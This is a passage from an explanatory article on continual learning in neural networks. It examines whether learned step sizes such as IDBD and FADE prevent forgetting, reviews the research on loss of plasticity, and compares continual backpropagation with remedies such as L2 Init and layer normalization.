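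In the most relevant recent work, Ramesh and colleagues, one of whom works at Sutton's university, developed FADE, an algorithm that learns a decay rate for each weight rather than a step size. Each weight shrinks towards zero unless new examples maintain it. FADE adjusts the decay rates with the same kind of calculation that IDBD uses for step sizes. On Sutton's test problem, IDBD and FADE together reduced the error from 1.49 to 1.25.

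They then applied FADE to the last layer of a network that sorts handwritten characters into 47 classes. The network received images one at a time and updated once on each. After every 2,500 images, the researchers shuffled the labels, so that an "A" might now count as a "7". Over 2,000 shuffles, average accuracy was 25.8% for ordinary gradient descent without decay, 61.2% for the best earlier method, which limits the size of the weights, and 80.7% for FADE. A well-chosen fixed decay rate for the whole last layer reached 80.1%, so in this test nearly all of the benefit came from applying decay to the right layer.

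FADE is still far from covering a large network, since its learned decay rates applied to only about 7,000 of some 290,000 weights. It succeeded by discarding old labels faster, which is appropriate when those labels will never come back.

### Knowledge that hasn't been needed for a while

The earlier courier network can be used to test whether learned step sizes prevent forgetting. It was trained to predict the $2 price of ordinary parcels, then trained on a run of $5 express parcels. With fixed step sizes, its weights moved from 2 and 0 towards 3.5 and 1.5, and it stopped predicting the right price for ordinary parcels. In this test, IDBD sets the step sizes, which start at 0.1, with the traces at zero and a meta step size of 0.1.

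The first express parcel produces an error of 3 and raises both weights by 0.3. The second produces an error of 2.4 and raises both weights again. Because these corrections are in the same direction as the first ones, both step sizes rise to about 0.107. The weights end up at 3.5 and 1.5 as before, but they get there sooner, so IDBD speeds up the forgetting in this example.

IDBD is working as designed. It can only respond to errors, and while nobody is sending ordinary parcels, the damage to the ordinary price causes none. By the time ordinary parcels return, say after 100 express ones, the trace for the basic weight has faded to almost nothing, so the algorithm can't connect the new errors with the step size that caused them. The ordinary parcels then push the basic weight down several times in a row, and IDBD raises its step size again, as if the ordinary price changed often, although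 it never changed.

Some old knowledge is safe, though, because the weight, step size and trace for an input don't change when that input is 0. A large network might keep its knowledge of tax law in weights whose inputs are 0 while it talks about cooking, so training on cooking wouldn't change them. This protection comes from how the network divides up its knowledge, and it works with fixed step sizes too. FADE weakens it, because the decay continues even when an input is 0. In Ramesh and colleagues' version of Sutton's test, the decay rates for the relevant weights settled near 0.02. At that rate, a weight that received no corrections would lose half its value in about 34 examples.

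Learned step sizes matter most for the weights that many subjects share. If examples arrive well mixed, a shared weight will receive conflicting corrections, and its step size will shrink until no single example can change the weight much. A small step size also grows slowly. With a meta step size of 0.1 and a steady correction of 1, IDBD needs about 15 corrections in the same direction to double a step size of 0.1, but about 350 to double one of 0.0001. Small step sizes that grow this slowly would protect a network from one strange conversation, which is the best argument for Sutton's view that tiny step sizes would keep most of the network's knowledge intact.

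It wouldn't protect the network from a long period of different work. SwiftTD also removes much of this inertia by dividing each change in bᵢ by the weight's own step size, so a tiny step size can double as quickly as a large one. This helps with picking up a new signal in a game, but not with preserving something learned long ago.

An accountant who spends the summer on other things still needs to know the tax rules in spring. MetaOptimize at least has a suitable objective, since next spring's errors are among the future errors it is supposed to minimise. But it can measure those errors only when spring comes, after the network has lost the rules. With the discount factor γ at 0.999, an error 10,000 examples away also counts for less than a ten-thousandth as much as the next one. Sharifnassab and colleagues avoided that problem by setting γ to 1 in their experiments, but they tried it only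 on data that didn't change.

"Totally curable" is also hard to reconcile with the big world hypothesis, under which an agent of limited size has to give up some knowledge of other places to do well where it is. Ramesh and colleagues accept that a finite agent can't retain everything it has learned. On that view, a cure could at most ensure that a network forgets what matters least. In the existing algorithms, what is kept depends on recent errors, which are a poor guide to the value of knowledge a person needs only once a year.

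No published experiment appears to have shown that learned step sizes prevent forgetting in a large network. In the interview, Sutton cited only continual backpropagation, which is meant to keep a network able to learn. The closest support comes from the sparse updating of Engram's Jessy Lin and her colleagues, which doesn't use learned step sizes.

For a convincing test, researchers would train a language model with a learned step size for every weight, teach it one subject, give it a long stream of other work, and then test it on the first subject without retraining it on that subject. They would compare it with a model of the same size trained with Adam, and check that both had learned the later material equally well, since a network can avoid forgetting by learning nothing new. Until somebody does this, it is a reasonable research bet that forgetting is "curable", but there is no evidence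 that it is "totally" curable.

### Why Javed wants to start from scratch

Javed doesn't think such a test would work on an existing model, which has acquired knowledge without learning how to learn. The model doesn't come with a record of which weights received conflicting corrections in training and which kept moving in the same direction. Adam's running averages can't replace that record, because one uses squared gradients, which lose their signs, and the other keeps the signs but usually covers only the last few steps of training.

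If someone gave a finished model equal step sizes and switched on IDBD, its first updates would be ordinary ones that change the whole network. IDBD would learn which weights to protect only from the effects of changing them. In a single stream of new material, the model's errors might never reflect the damage to what it learned earlier, which is the same problem the courier network has.

A developer who still has the training data could get around this by running a varied sample of it through the finished model and letting the algorithm learn the step sizes before any new material arrives. Sharifnassab and colleagues calculate that under their method, a step size can grow or shrink more than 20,000-fold in 10,000 training steps, far fewer than a full training run takes. Learning separate step sizes for billions of weights would be noisier and probably take longer, but IDBD doesn't require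 the weights to start at random values. Javed didn't discuss this option. Like mixing old data into new training, it wouldn't work for someone with a personal copy of a model, because they wouldn't have the original data.

A better reason for starting from scratch may be how the knowledge is arranged. Ordinary training mixes all subjects together, so nothing pushes the network to store old and new ones in separate weights. If the knowledge of two subjects is thoroughly entangled, no set of step sizes may let the network revise one without changing the other. A network that had learned its step sizes from the beginning might have stored its knowledge differently, with the changeable knowledge in the weights that moved most easily. This is plausible, but experiments with a last layer or a linear system can't confirm it.

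Javed compared Oak Lab's plan with work from 2016 to 2018, when many researchers were trying to make networks learn how to learn. He said they had worked in a much more limited setting, with "a distribution of problems" to practise on. In this kind of work, a program usually learns on one short problem, gets a score, then returns to its starting point and tries another. Over thousands of attempts, an outer program improves the way the first one learns. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) describes a well-known method from 2016 this way, as learning an optimizer offline over many lifetimes, and contrasts it with IDBD, which adjusts step sizes during a single lifetime.

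Oak Lab wants to do this from a single stream of experience, where the agent can't go back and try again. Javed's claim that nobody had explored the general setting overlooks his co-founder's work. IDBD learned from a single stream in 1992, and Degris and colleagues cite a 1999 extension of it to networks with several layers. Nobody seems to have made it work in a large network.

In the older setting, researchers control the practice problems and can include old material in the score, so the outer program favours ways of learning that preserve it. In a single stream, old knowledge affects the score only when it happens to be needed again.

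## Whether networks lose the ability to learn as training goes on

Sutton's cure has two parts. Learned step sizes are supposed to protect what a network knows, and a steady supply of new random units is meant to help a network that has become bad at learning. His evidence for the second part is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* paper he wrote with five others and mentioned in the Sequoia Capital interview. The researchers trained networks on very long series of tasks and measured how well they learned each new one.

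### Thousands of tasks in a row

The main experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Dohare and colleagues paired up 1,000 classes of object, so one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the same six-layer network on 1,200 images, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 images it hadn't seen. They set the network's weights randomly before the first task and carried them over from each task to the next, resetting only the connections to its two output units.

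*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), a preprint by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, or from 22 errors in 200 test images to 46. A linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, does about as well, so the deep network had lost nearly all the benefit of its extra layers. Changing the step size changed when the decline began but didn't prevent it. With the largest of the three reported step sizes, the network did best on the first two tasks but ended up less accurate than the linear network.

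Forgetting can't explain this result, because the score for each task counts only the new pair of classes. Completely forgetting cats and houses would not lower a network's score on a later task with school buses. The tasks also stayed equally difficult on average, so a lower score means the network was learning less from the same amount of training.

The second experiment used MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. The researchers chose a random rearrangement of the 784 pixels and applied it to every image. The network's design didn't depend on which pixels were neighbours, so the scrambled images were no harder for it to learn than the originals. Each rearrangement counted as one task and was used for one pass through the images, for up to 800 tasks. The network had three hidden layers of 2,000 units. It classified each image before training on it, and its score was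 the share it classified correctly, so the score reflected how quickly it learned as well as its final performance. The score rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily.

This problem required so little computation that it could be repeated under many conditions. Over 150 tasks, performance fell most in networks with 100 units per layer, but it fell somewhat even in those with 10,000. It also fell when the rearrangement changed only once every million images.

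In the third experiment, an 18-layer network first learned to recognise five classes of image from the CIFAR-100 dataset. The researchers then added five classes at a time until there were 100. Telling more classes apart is harder, so at each stage they compared the network with a new one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training improved accuracy at first but reduced it after 40 classes, and by the end the network's accuracy was 5% lower than the new one's. The researchers also kept training the network on the old classes. They found no relation between how long ago a class had been added and how accurately the network recognised it, whereas forgetting should have lowered accuracy most on the oldest classes.

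The last main experiment used a simulated ant-shaped robot with eight joints, which earned rewards for moving forwards. It learned with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm also used to train language models from human feedback. Every 2 million time steps, the friction of the floor changed to a value within a hundredfold range, and the ant had to adapt its walk. It did well until the first change, then got worse and worse. This was partly because of the optimizer, Adam, which at its usual settings can make a very large update after a sudden large error. With better settings the ant did much better, but its performance still declined after the first two changes.

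The ant also failed when the friction never changed. Its rewards rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Researchers typically stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, which may be why few had noticed the collapse. A learning robot's data change even when the friction is constant, because its behaviour determines what it experiences. But this is weaker evidence of lost plasticity than the image experiments, because Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse both to the ant forgetting how to walk well and to its being unable to relearn it.

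### What happens to the units and weights

The learning algorithm didn't change between the first task and the last, so the difference has to be in the weights. In the scrambled-digit experiment, Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompanied the decline.

More and more units died. The most common type of unit outputs 0 whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. A very small version of the courier network can show how one sudden error may switch such a unit off for good. Suppose the network has one unit in the middle and two weights, w and v, with

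estimate = v × max(0, w)

At w = 1 and v = 4, the network estimates that a delivery costs $4. Then the price drops to $1, so the error is −3. With a step size of 0.1, backpropagation changes w by 0.1 × (−3) × 4 = −1.2 and v by 0.1 × (−3) × 1 = −0.3. Now w is −0.2, so the unit and the network both output 0. The estimate is $1 too low, but backpropagation no longer changes either weight, so the network will keep estimating $0. If the price had fallen by 10 cents with each parcel, the unit would have stayed active and the estimate would have followed the price down to $1.

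At the start of each task, the researchers showed the network 2,000 random images and counted a unit as dead if it output 0 for all of them. At a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks.

The remaining weights grew. Large weights tend to make the error much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, so a step size small enough to be safe in the sensitive directions is too small to make progress in the rest. Adam may also be slow to change large weights because the step size limits each update, according to an earlier suggestion reported in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023). With a step size of 0.001, moving a weight from 0.1 to −0.1 takes about 200 updates, while moving one from 10 to −10 takes about 20,000.

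The units also became more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank of each layer, which is roughly the number of distinct patterns in its activity:

effective rank = exp(−sum of pₖ × ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the strength of pattern k as a share of the total. If a layer's activity has four equally strong patterns, its effective rank is 4. If one pattern makes up 97% of the activity and three others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, and most of the units duplicate one another. This can be adequate for the current task, but the next task starts from this narrow set of patterns, and the researchers suggest that the loss of effective rank builds up from task to task.

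Small random weights have none of these faults, which is what Sutton means when he says that the initial variety gets used up. His description is a fair summary of the measurements, but it doesn't identify a cause. Dohare and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear which properties of a random start matter.

### Causes and symptoms

Dohare and colleagues call dead units, large weights and low effective rank "correlates" of the decline, and think each explains part of it. One of their own results shows that the three don't explain all of it. Networks trained with dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, lost more plasticity than ordinary networks, even though they had about as many dead units, weights of similar size and similar effective rank.

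*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested several of these explanations by looking for counterexamples. For every quantity it examined, including weight size and feature rank, higher values went with better learning on some problems and worse learning on others. For example, whether large weights went with good or bad learning depended on what the network observed. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) also found that no earlier explanation covered every case it tried.

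These results show that no single quantity is the whole explanation, but any of them could still be one of several causes. Testing this requires changing one thing at a time, as Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did at Google DeepMind in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*. They trained a network to output a random number for each MNIST image, with the same constant added to every number, then gave it new random numbers to learn. The larger the constant, the worse the network learned the new numbers. The first task stayed the same while the network learned it, so the damage doesn't always require a changing task.

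This probably happens because the network represents the constant with one very strong pattern, which obscures the patterns that distinguish one image from another. The constant is like a $1,000 tax added to every courier price. The problem arises naturally in reinforcement learning, where an agent predicts the sum of its future rewards. An agent that earns 1 at each step, and weights each later reward at 99% of the one before, has to predict totals of about 100 once it has learned to do well.

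Lyle and colleagues also saw units die when they trained a network on randomly labelled digits, then shuffled the labels and continued training. The network first had to unlearn its confident predictions, which were now all wrong. During this phase, as in the courier example, the corrections to a unit often pushed its weighted sum in the same direction for every image, and the number of dead units rose sharply. Some dead units recovered later, when the corrections became more varied.

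A unit can also fail in the opposite way, when its weighted sum is positive for every example. It then passes the sum on unchanged, like a unit in a linear network. Lyle and colleagues call this a "zombie unit". Zombie units still receive corrections, so they aren't counted as dead, but a network with too many of them can no longer represent anything complicated.

Their account of large weights explains some of the contradictions in the earlier work. Growing weights harm learning, but a dead unit passes no corrections back, so the weights behind it stop growing. A network in which most units have died can therefore end up with smaller weights than one that still learns reasonably well. This means weight size can be a poor measure of how far learning has declined, even when growing weights are a cause of the decline.

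The best evidence that these faults cause the decline is that networks largely keep their plasticity when researchers prevent them. Lyle and colleagues combined layer normalization, which rescales the weighted sums in a layer to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a penalty on large weights. Fixing one fault alone didn't always prevent the decline. With both measures, accuracy tended to improve over a series of 20 tasks. Each task lasted 75,000 updates, for a total of 1.5 million, compared with about 6 million updates over 2,000 tasks for the ImageNet networks.

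Dohare and colleagues had found that normalization eventually made the decline worse, but they tested a different kind. Theirs relies on running averages over earlier examples, which may be out of date after a change of task, while layer normalization, which the other group tested, uses only the current example.

There is less reason to think that low rank and lost variety cause the loss of plasticity. Lyle and colleagues compared three networks that had lost plasticity, one through large targets and two through shuffled labels. They found that in all three, correcting one example changed the network's other answers much more than it would in a new network, and changed them all in much the same way. Since different kinds of damage led to this state, it looks more like a common result than a separate cause. It would also make forgetting worse, because the network couldn't correct one answer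 without changing others.

As for variety, linear networks show that sustained learning doesn't always need new randomness. Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2024), in *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features*, proved that a network with one linear layer can go on learning new tasks indefinitely. For each task, they put a limit on how much worse the network does than the best possible weights:

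shortfall < 2D(1 − αμ)ᵀ ÷ (αT × (1 − (1 − αμ)ᵀ))

T is the number of updates per task, α the step size, μ the minimum curvature of the error and D a bound on the size of the best weights. The limit shrinks as T grows and does not depend on the number of earlier tasks, because the error of a linear network has a single lowest point, which gradient steps will reach from wherever the last task left the weights.

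Lewandowski and colleagues also trained linear and nonlinear networks of up to 16 layers on digits whose labels they kept reshuffling. The linear networks kept learning at every depth. Networks with the usual nonlinear units did much better on the first few tasks, but ended up below the linear network of the same depth in every case. So nonlinear units were essential to the problem, at least in these experiments. But a purely linear network isn't a useful alternative, because it can't represent most of what people want a network to learn.

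Theory about nonlinear units is less advanced. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* analyses the smallest possible case, a single unit of the type that can die, trained by gradient descent, and concludes that resetting the unit is necessary. An adversary chooses the targets in this analysis, so it describes the worst case, and ordinary data may cause much less trouble.

### When the world changes gradually

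Most of these experiments change the whole task at once. A person who starts a new job still speaks the same language and uses the same software, so it matters whether networks also lose plasticity under milder changes.

Lyle and colleagues gave networks random labels for a set of images and replaced between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time. They replaced smaller portions more often, so that the total change was the same. Replacing all the labels at once did the most damage. Replacing 10% at a time still led to a marked decline, but replacing 1% hardly affected the networks.

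Liu and Mou (2026) made the point more general in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* They took standard tests, such as the scrambled images, and added intermediate stages between tasks, either by blending the old and new images or by replacing some old examples with new ones. On all four benchmarks, networks kept their plasticity longer when the change was gradual. They conclude that the usual tests may exaggerate the loss of plasticity. Their example of realistic change is the word "sick", which has come to mean "cool" without losing its older sense.

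They also explain why gradual change should help. Imagine the error as a landscape in which training has brought the weights to the bottom of a basin. A sudden change of task can leave them stranded somewhere poor in a new landscape. If the landscape changes slightly, the weights are still inside the same basin, and gradient steps take them to its new bottom. Their theorem guarantees this for changes up to a size of about

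ε = (r − c) ÷ (r − c + size of the weights)

where r is the radius of the basin and c limits how far the weights are from the bottom when the change comes. If r is 1, c is 0.5 and the size of the weights is 9.5, the landscape can safely change by 5% at a time. If the weights are ten times larger, the figure is about 0.5%. The guarantee therefore gets weaker as weights grow, which fits the experiments. It also assumes that a change only stretches or turns the landscape a little, so that no basin ever disappears, and new facts about the world needn't be so well behaved.

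An experiment by Dohare and colleagues suggests that gradual change doesn't remove the problem entirely. They trained a network with only five hidden units to imitate a fixed network with 100, while the inputs drifted slowly, one binary digit at a time. As in the big world hypothesis, the learner was too small to copy its target exactly, so it had to keep adjusting its approximation to the current inputs. They tried six types of unit over 3 million examples. The error eventually rose with all of them, and with two of the most common types it reached the level of a linear network. Five units is extreme, but this experiment is the closest to the situation Sutton and Javed say every agent faces.

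### Whether it happens to language models

ChatGPT and Claude learn nothing from their users because their developers choose to freeze the weights, not because of loss of plasticity. Loss of plasticity would matter only if a developer let a language model keep learning after its release.

Dohare and colleagues didn't test that. They wrote that a systematic study takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training one network. Even for a model that costs $1 million to train, the study would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. A first test could use a much smaller model, though, like the one Sharifnassab and colleagues trained on children's stories, which had only 15 million weights.

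Some newer research comes closer to language models. Two of Liu and Mou's benchmarks use text. In one, a network memorises pairs of random strings, and in the other it learns a cipher whose key changes from task to task. Both are useful for measuring plasticity, but they leave out most of what makes language learnable, since knowing one cipher key doesn't help predict the next.

Other researchers have studied vision transformers, which apply the basic design of language models to images. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) includes them in its tests of a method that resets the least useful weights of a pretrained network before fine-tuning. The paper builds on research into resetting individual weights, which Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues compared with resetting whole units in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural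 networks* (2025). Hernandez-Garcia's 2026 thesis also covers vision transformers. Despite the shared design, results from these networks are only indirect evidence about a language model trained on trillions of words across a wide range of subjects.

There are good reasons to expect language models to keep more of their ability to learn than the networks in the *Nature* paper did. They are far larger, and larger networks lost less of that ability. They normally use some form of both measures that worked for Lyle and colleagues, which are normalization throughout the network and a penalty on large weights. Their training data are also thoroughly mixed, so they rarely encounter the sudden, total change in data that kills units fastest.

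But language models also have weaknesses. Developers usually train them with Adam, which did very badly on the scrambled digits, where about 60% of the units died. Lyle and colleagues point out that large weights can also disable attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each word influences another. If a head scores one word 1 point higher than another, the first word gets 73% of the attention, and a small correction to the scores will shift that share noticeably. If the weights grow until the difference is 10, the first word gets 99.995%, and the same correction has about 4,000 times less effect.

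The problem is probably small for ordinary fine-tuning. The network that learned CIFAR-100 in stages still benefited from its earlier training until it reached 40 classes. Dohare and colleagues think the damage builds up over many tasks, so they don't expect methods that preserve plasticity to help much when a model learns only a few more tasks.

Millidge remarks that base models eventually level off, which could be a sign of such damage. It could also mean that the model has learned most of what it has room for, or that its developers have reduced the step size almost to zero. The usual test, comparing the model with a fresh network, wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a model that already knows English will learn a new company's procedures faster than a network with random weights, even if it has lost much of its plasticity. A better experiment would be to save copies of one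 model at many points in a long training run, teach each copy the same unfamiliar material with the same step size, and see whether the later copies need more examples.

How soon a loss of the ability to learn would matter depends on how often the model learns. Even if each of Cursor's five-hour cycles were as disruptive as a new ImageNet task, 2,000 cycles would take nearly 14 months, and most developers replace their models sooner. Sutton and Javed want an agent that learns at every moment. At 50 tokens a second, a model that updated its weights after each token would make 6 million updates, as many as in the whole ImageNet experiment, in about 33 hours. Most of those updates would involve the same few subjects, so the model might stay plastic for much longer. But Oak Lab wants an agent that never needs replacing, so it can't count on replacing the agent before its ability to learn declines.

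## Whether continual backpropagation restores the ability to learn

Continual backpropagation replaces a few units at a time so that a network can keep learning instead of being discarded. Dohare and colleagues designed it to prevent loss of plasticity and tested it on the long series of tasks that had revealed the problem. In the interview, Sutton offered it as the second half of a solution to forgetting, but those tests didn't measure forgetting.

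### How the algorithm replaces units

After each example or batch, the training program goes through these steps, repeating steps 2 to 5 for every hidden layer:

1. It takes an ordinary gradient step.
2. It adds 1 to the age of each unit and updates the unit's utility, a running estimate of how much the unit contributes to the next layer: new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|.
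3. It lists the units that are old enough to judge, meaning those whose age exceeds a fixed number of updates called the maturity threshold.
4. It multiplies the number of listed units by a very small replacement rate and adds the result to a counter. When the counter passes 1, the program removes the listed unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from the counter.
5. It puts a new unit in the empty place, with random incoming weights like those at the start of training, outgoing weights of 0, and an age and utility of 0.

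Suppose that the courier network has three units in its middle layer and a maturity threshold of 100:

| Unit | Age | Output | Outgoing weight | Effect on the estimate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 2 | 2 | +$4.00 | 4 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −$0.10 | 0.1 |
| C | 40 | 1 | 0.05 | +$0.05 | 0.01 |

The network's estimate is $3.95. Unit C has the lowest utility but is too young to judge, so the program replaces B with a new unit. Suppose its random incoming weights give it an output of 1 for this parcel. Its outgoing weight is 0, so it adds nothing to the estimate, which rises to $4.05 only because B is gone. If the new unit had started with a random outgoing weight of −3, the estimate would have dropped to $1.05. The zero weights therefore keep the new unit from disrupting what the network already does.

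Suppose the right price is $5.05, so the error is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the new unit's outgoing weight rises to 0.1. Its incoming weights don't change at this step, because backpropagation multiplies their correction by the outgoing weight, which was still 0. The network therefore starts using the unit with its random incoming weights, and later corrections adjust those weights too.

The maturity threshold is necessary because a new unit starts with a utility of 0. Without it, the program would usually remove the newest unit at the next opportunity, before backpropagation had made it useful. Utility is also a running average, so it lags behind a new unit's actual contribution. After 100 updates, a unit that has contributed a steady amount from the start has a utility of only 63% of that amount.

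The replacement rate sets how quickly continual backpropagation replaces old units with new, randomly initialized ones. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, Dohare and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001. For a layer of 512 units, that gives 512 × 0.00001 = 0.00512 replacements per update, or about one every 200 updates.

This procedure removes dead units automatically. Once a unit outputs 0 for every example, its utility halves every 69 updates, and it soon reaches the bottom of the list. The formula works less well for units that can get stuck at a high output, such as the common tanh unit, whose output ranges from −1 to 1. A tanh unit whose output is always close to 1 can barely learn, yet the formula gives it a high utility. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), a study of learning robots, therefore redefines the utility to give higher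 values to tanh units that still have room to change.

In their preprint, Dohare and colleagues tested several rules for choosing which units to remove, using a small problem with slowly changing inputs. Removing units at random did worse than using their measure of utility. This measure was more complicated than the one in *Nature*. It counted only the part of a unit's output that varied, and it also favoured units with small incoming weights, because such units can change quickly.

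### Random units as guesses

In Sequoia Capital's interview, Sutton described the new random units as the "generate" part of generate and test, and said that "the operation of backprop is the tester". More exactly, backpropagation enlarges a useful unit's outgoing weights, which raises its score in the utility formula. Dohare and colleagues trace the idea to Pandemonium, a 1959 design by Selfridge. Mahmood and Sutton published their own version in 2013, but it worked only for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

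Sutton wants to do more than follow gradients, which he considers "a very slow process". A gradient step changes a weight only in a direction that already looks helpful, and he doubts that such steps can keep producing more complex features. A dead unit is the extreme case because its gradient is 0, so gradient steps leave its weights unchanged. A new random unit may respond to a combination of inputs that no existing unit was close to detecting, so it can lead the network to features that small corrections would never have found.

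One result seems to support Sutton on speed. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, a network with continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the training images, while a fresh network needed about 125. But the fresh network had no earlier learning to draw on, so the advantage could come from features the other network had kept and not from its new random units. To test his claim, researchers would have to compare his algorithm with a method that also kept old features and plasticity but used gradients alone.

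### Results on long series of tasks

Continual backpropagation prevented most or all of the decline in the main experiments. The settings varied a great deal:

| Test | Replacement rate | Maturity threshold | Updates per replacement in a layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ImageNet classes | 0.0003 | 100 | 27 | More accurate on the 5,000th task than on the first |
| CIFAR-100, five classes at a time | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 200 | 76.13% on all 100 classes, with no loss compared with retraining from scratch |
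| Ant robot with changing friction | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 78 | Little or no decline |

The intervals in the table are for layers of 128, 512 and 256 units, and they allow for units that are too young to replace. After a long run, those units make up a predictable share of the layer:

share too young = (rate × threshold) ÷ (1 + rate × threshold)

The share is about 3% for the ImageNet network and 1% for the CIFAR-100 network, but half for the ant's networks. "A few" replacements can add up, because each ImageNet task took 3,000 updates, enough for about 110 replacements in a layer of 128 units. The program may have replaced some units many times and others never.

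On the scrambled digits, accuracy didn't decline over 800 tasks, and this held for a wide range of replacement rates. The network had almost no dead units, its weights stopped growing, and its effective rank stayed high. It also did better than a network that was reset before each task, so it was still benefiting from earlier learning.

For the simulated ant, Dohare and colleagues combined continual backpropagation with a small penalty on large weights, because otherwise the results depended too much on the exact settings. Even with the penalty, the results still depended on the replacement rate. With both measures, the ant kept improving for 50 million steps on a floor with constant friction, where the ordinary algorithm's performance had collapsed. The performance of two other simulated robots also stopped declining. In the preprint's version of the experiment, which had much larger changes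 in friction and no such penalty, performance still declined slightly.

Dohare and colleagues chose the settings for ImageNet by trying several combinations over all 5,000 tasks and keeping the one with the best average performance. This is a fair way to compare algorithms because they tuned the other methods in the same way. But an agent that learns throughout its only lifetime can't repeat that lifetime to find the best settings, so it needs an algorithm that works across a wide range of settings or adjusts them as it learns.

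### Simpler remedies

The simplest alternative is L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights that pulls every weight slightly towards 0 at each update. Most deep learning software already offers it. On the ImageNet pairs, L2 regularization alone let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks, though continual backpropagation was more accurate. On the scrambled digits, it only slowed the decline. It kept the weights small, but units kept dying and the effective rank kept falling. In the ant experiment, the penalty had to be so strong that the ant got stuck in a mediocre way of walking.

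Shrink and perturb adds a little random noise to the weights as well as pulling them towards 0. The noise can make a dead unit active again, and on the scrambled digits the method prevented almost all of the decline. On CIFAR-100 it only reduced the decline, and on the ant it was not much better than L2. Too little noise has no effect, and too much makes the decline worse.

Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, proposed pulling each weight towards its own starting value instead of towards 0:

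penalty = strength × sum of (weight − initial weight)²

L2 Init pulls each weight toward its initial value. When the current task no longer depends on a weight, nothing opposes this pull, and the weight gradually returns to where it began. The method adds one setting, compared with three for continual backpropagation. Kumar and colleagues tested both on five image problems, and L2 Init did as well as or better than continual backpropagation on four. Ordinary L2 did badly on three of the five.

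Kumar and colleagues used small networks. Their network for scrambled digits had about 90,000 weights, compared with 9.6 million in Dohare and colleagues' version. L2 Init still worked when Kumar and colleagues made the layers four times wider. Their ImageNet series was also much shorter, with 500 tasks and 10 passes through the images for each, so it provides weaker evidence about what happens in the long run.

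In the same experiments, Kumar and colleagues ran continual backpropagation with Adam, and the network learned well even though its weights grew surprisingly large. Dohare and colleagues credit the method's success partly to small weights. Small weights may help, but they can't be essential in every case.

Two more remedies change the network's design. Lyle and colleagues combined layer normalization with a penalty on large weights, which kept networks learning over 20 tasks without adding new units. Kumar and colleagues found that layer normalization alone prevented only some of the loss of learning ability.

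Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado, who proved that a linear network can keep learning, also proposed deep Fourier features, a kind of unit that is always partly linear. Each unit passes on both the sine and the cosine of its weighted sum. The slope of the sine is the cosine, and the slope of the cosine is minus the sine, so

(slope of the sine)² + (slope of the cosine)² = 1

The two slopes can never be 0 at the same time, so the unit can't go completely flat as a dead unit does. Lewandowski and colleagues found that networks built this way learned much better over long series of image tasks than networks with the most common type of unit. However, each unit has two outputs, so the network needs either more weights in the next layer or fewer units.

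Vivek Farias and Adam Jozefiak also reset units, but changed the rule for choosing them. In *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, their method records how long each unit usually goes between activations, and resets a unit when its current gap is longer than nearly all of its past gaps. With a cut-off of 99.9%, it would reset a unit that normally responds to a random half of all examples after about 10 examples without a response. It would wait about 6,900 examples for a unit that normally responds to one in a thousand, so a specialised unit isn't reset just because it is rarely active. Farias and Jozefiak report that their method consistently beat its competitors on a range of problems and network designs. The cut-off is the only setting to choose.

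Networks can keep learning without fresh randomness, so these results don't support the *Nature* paper's general claim that sustained deep learning "requires a random, non-gradient component". In the paper's own ImageNet experiment, L2 regularization maintained plasticity without such a component. L2 Init reuses the random initial weights and never draws new random numbers. Fresh randomness is still an effective remedy, and on the scrambled digits it clearly provided a benefit that L2 did not.

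### Layer normalization, transformers and robots

Dohare and colleagues tested continual backpropagation on small networks. The largest, used for CIFAR-100, had roughly 11 million weights. Llama 3 70B has more than 6,000 times as many, and its design is very different. The few later comparisons that use more modern designs are less favourable to continual backpropagation.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, who include Sutton, asked whether it is better to replace whole units or individual weights. Their new algorithm estimates how useful each weight is, either from its size or from

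utility of a weight = |weight × gradient|

The second formula approximates how much the error would change if the weight became 0. At regular intervals, the program resets the weights with the lowest utility, either to new random values or to the average starting value, which is usually 0.

On scrambled digits, replacing weights and replacing units worked equally well in networks with enough units and no layer normalization. Replacing weights worked better when the layers were small or used layer normalization. In a small layer, each unit probably serves several purposes, so removing one does more damage. Layer normalization may make replacing units less effective because it rescales each unit's weighted sum using the average and spread of the whole layer. A new unit with outgoing weights of 0 still changes the average and spread, which changes the output of every other unit.

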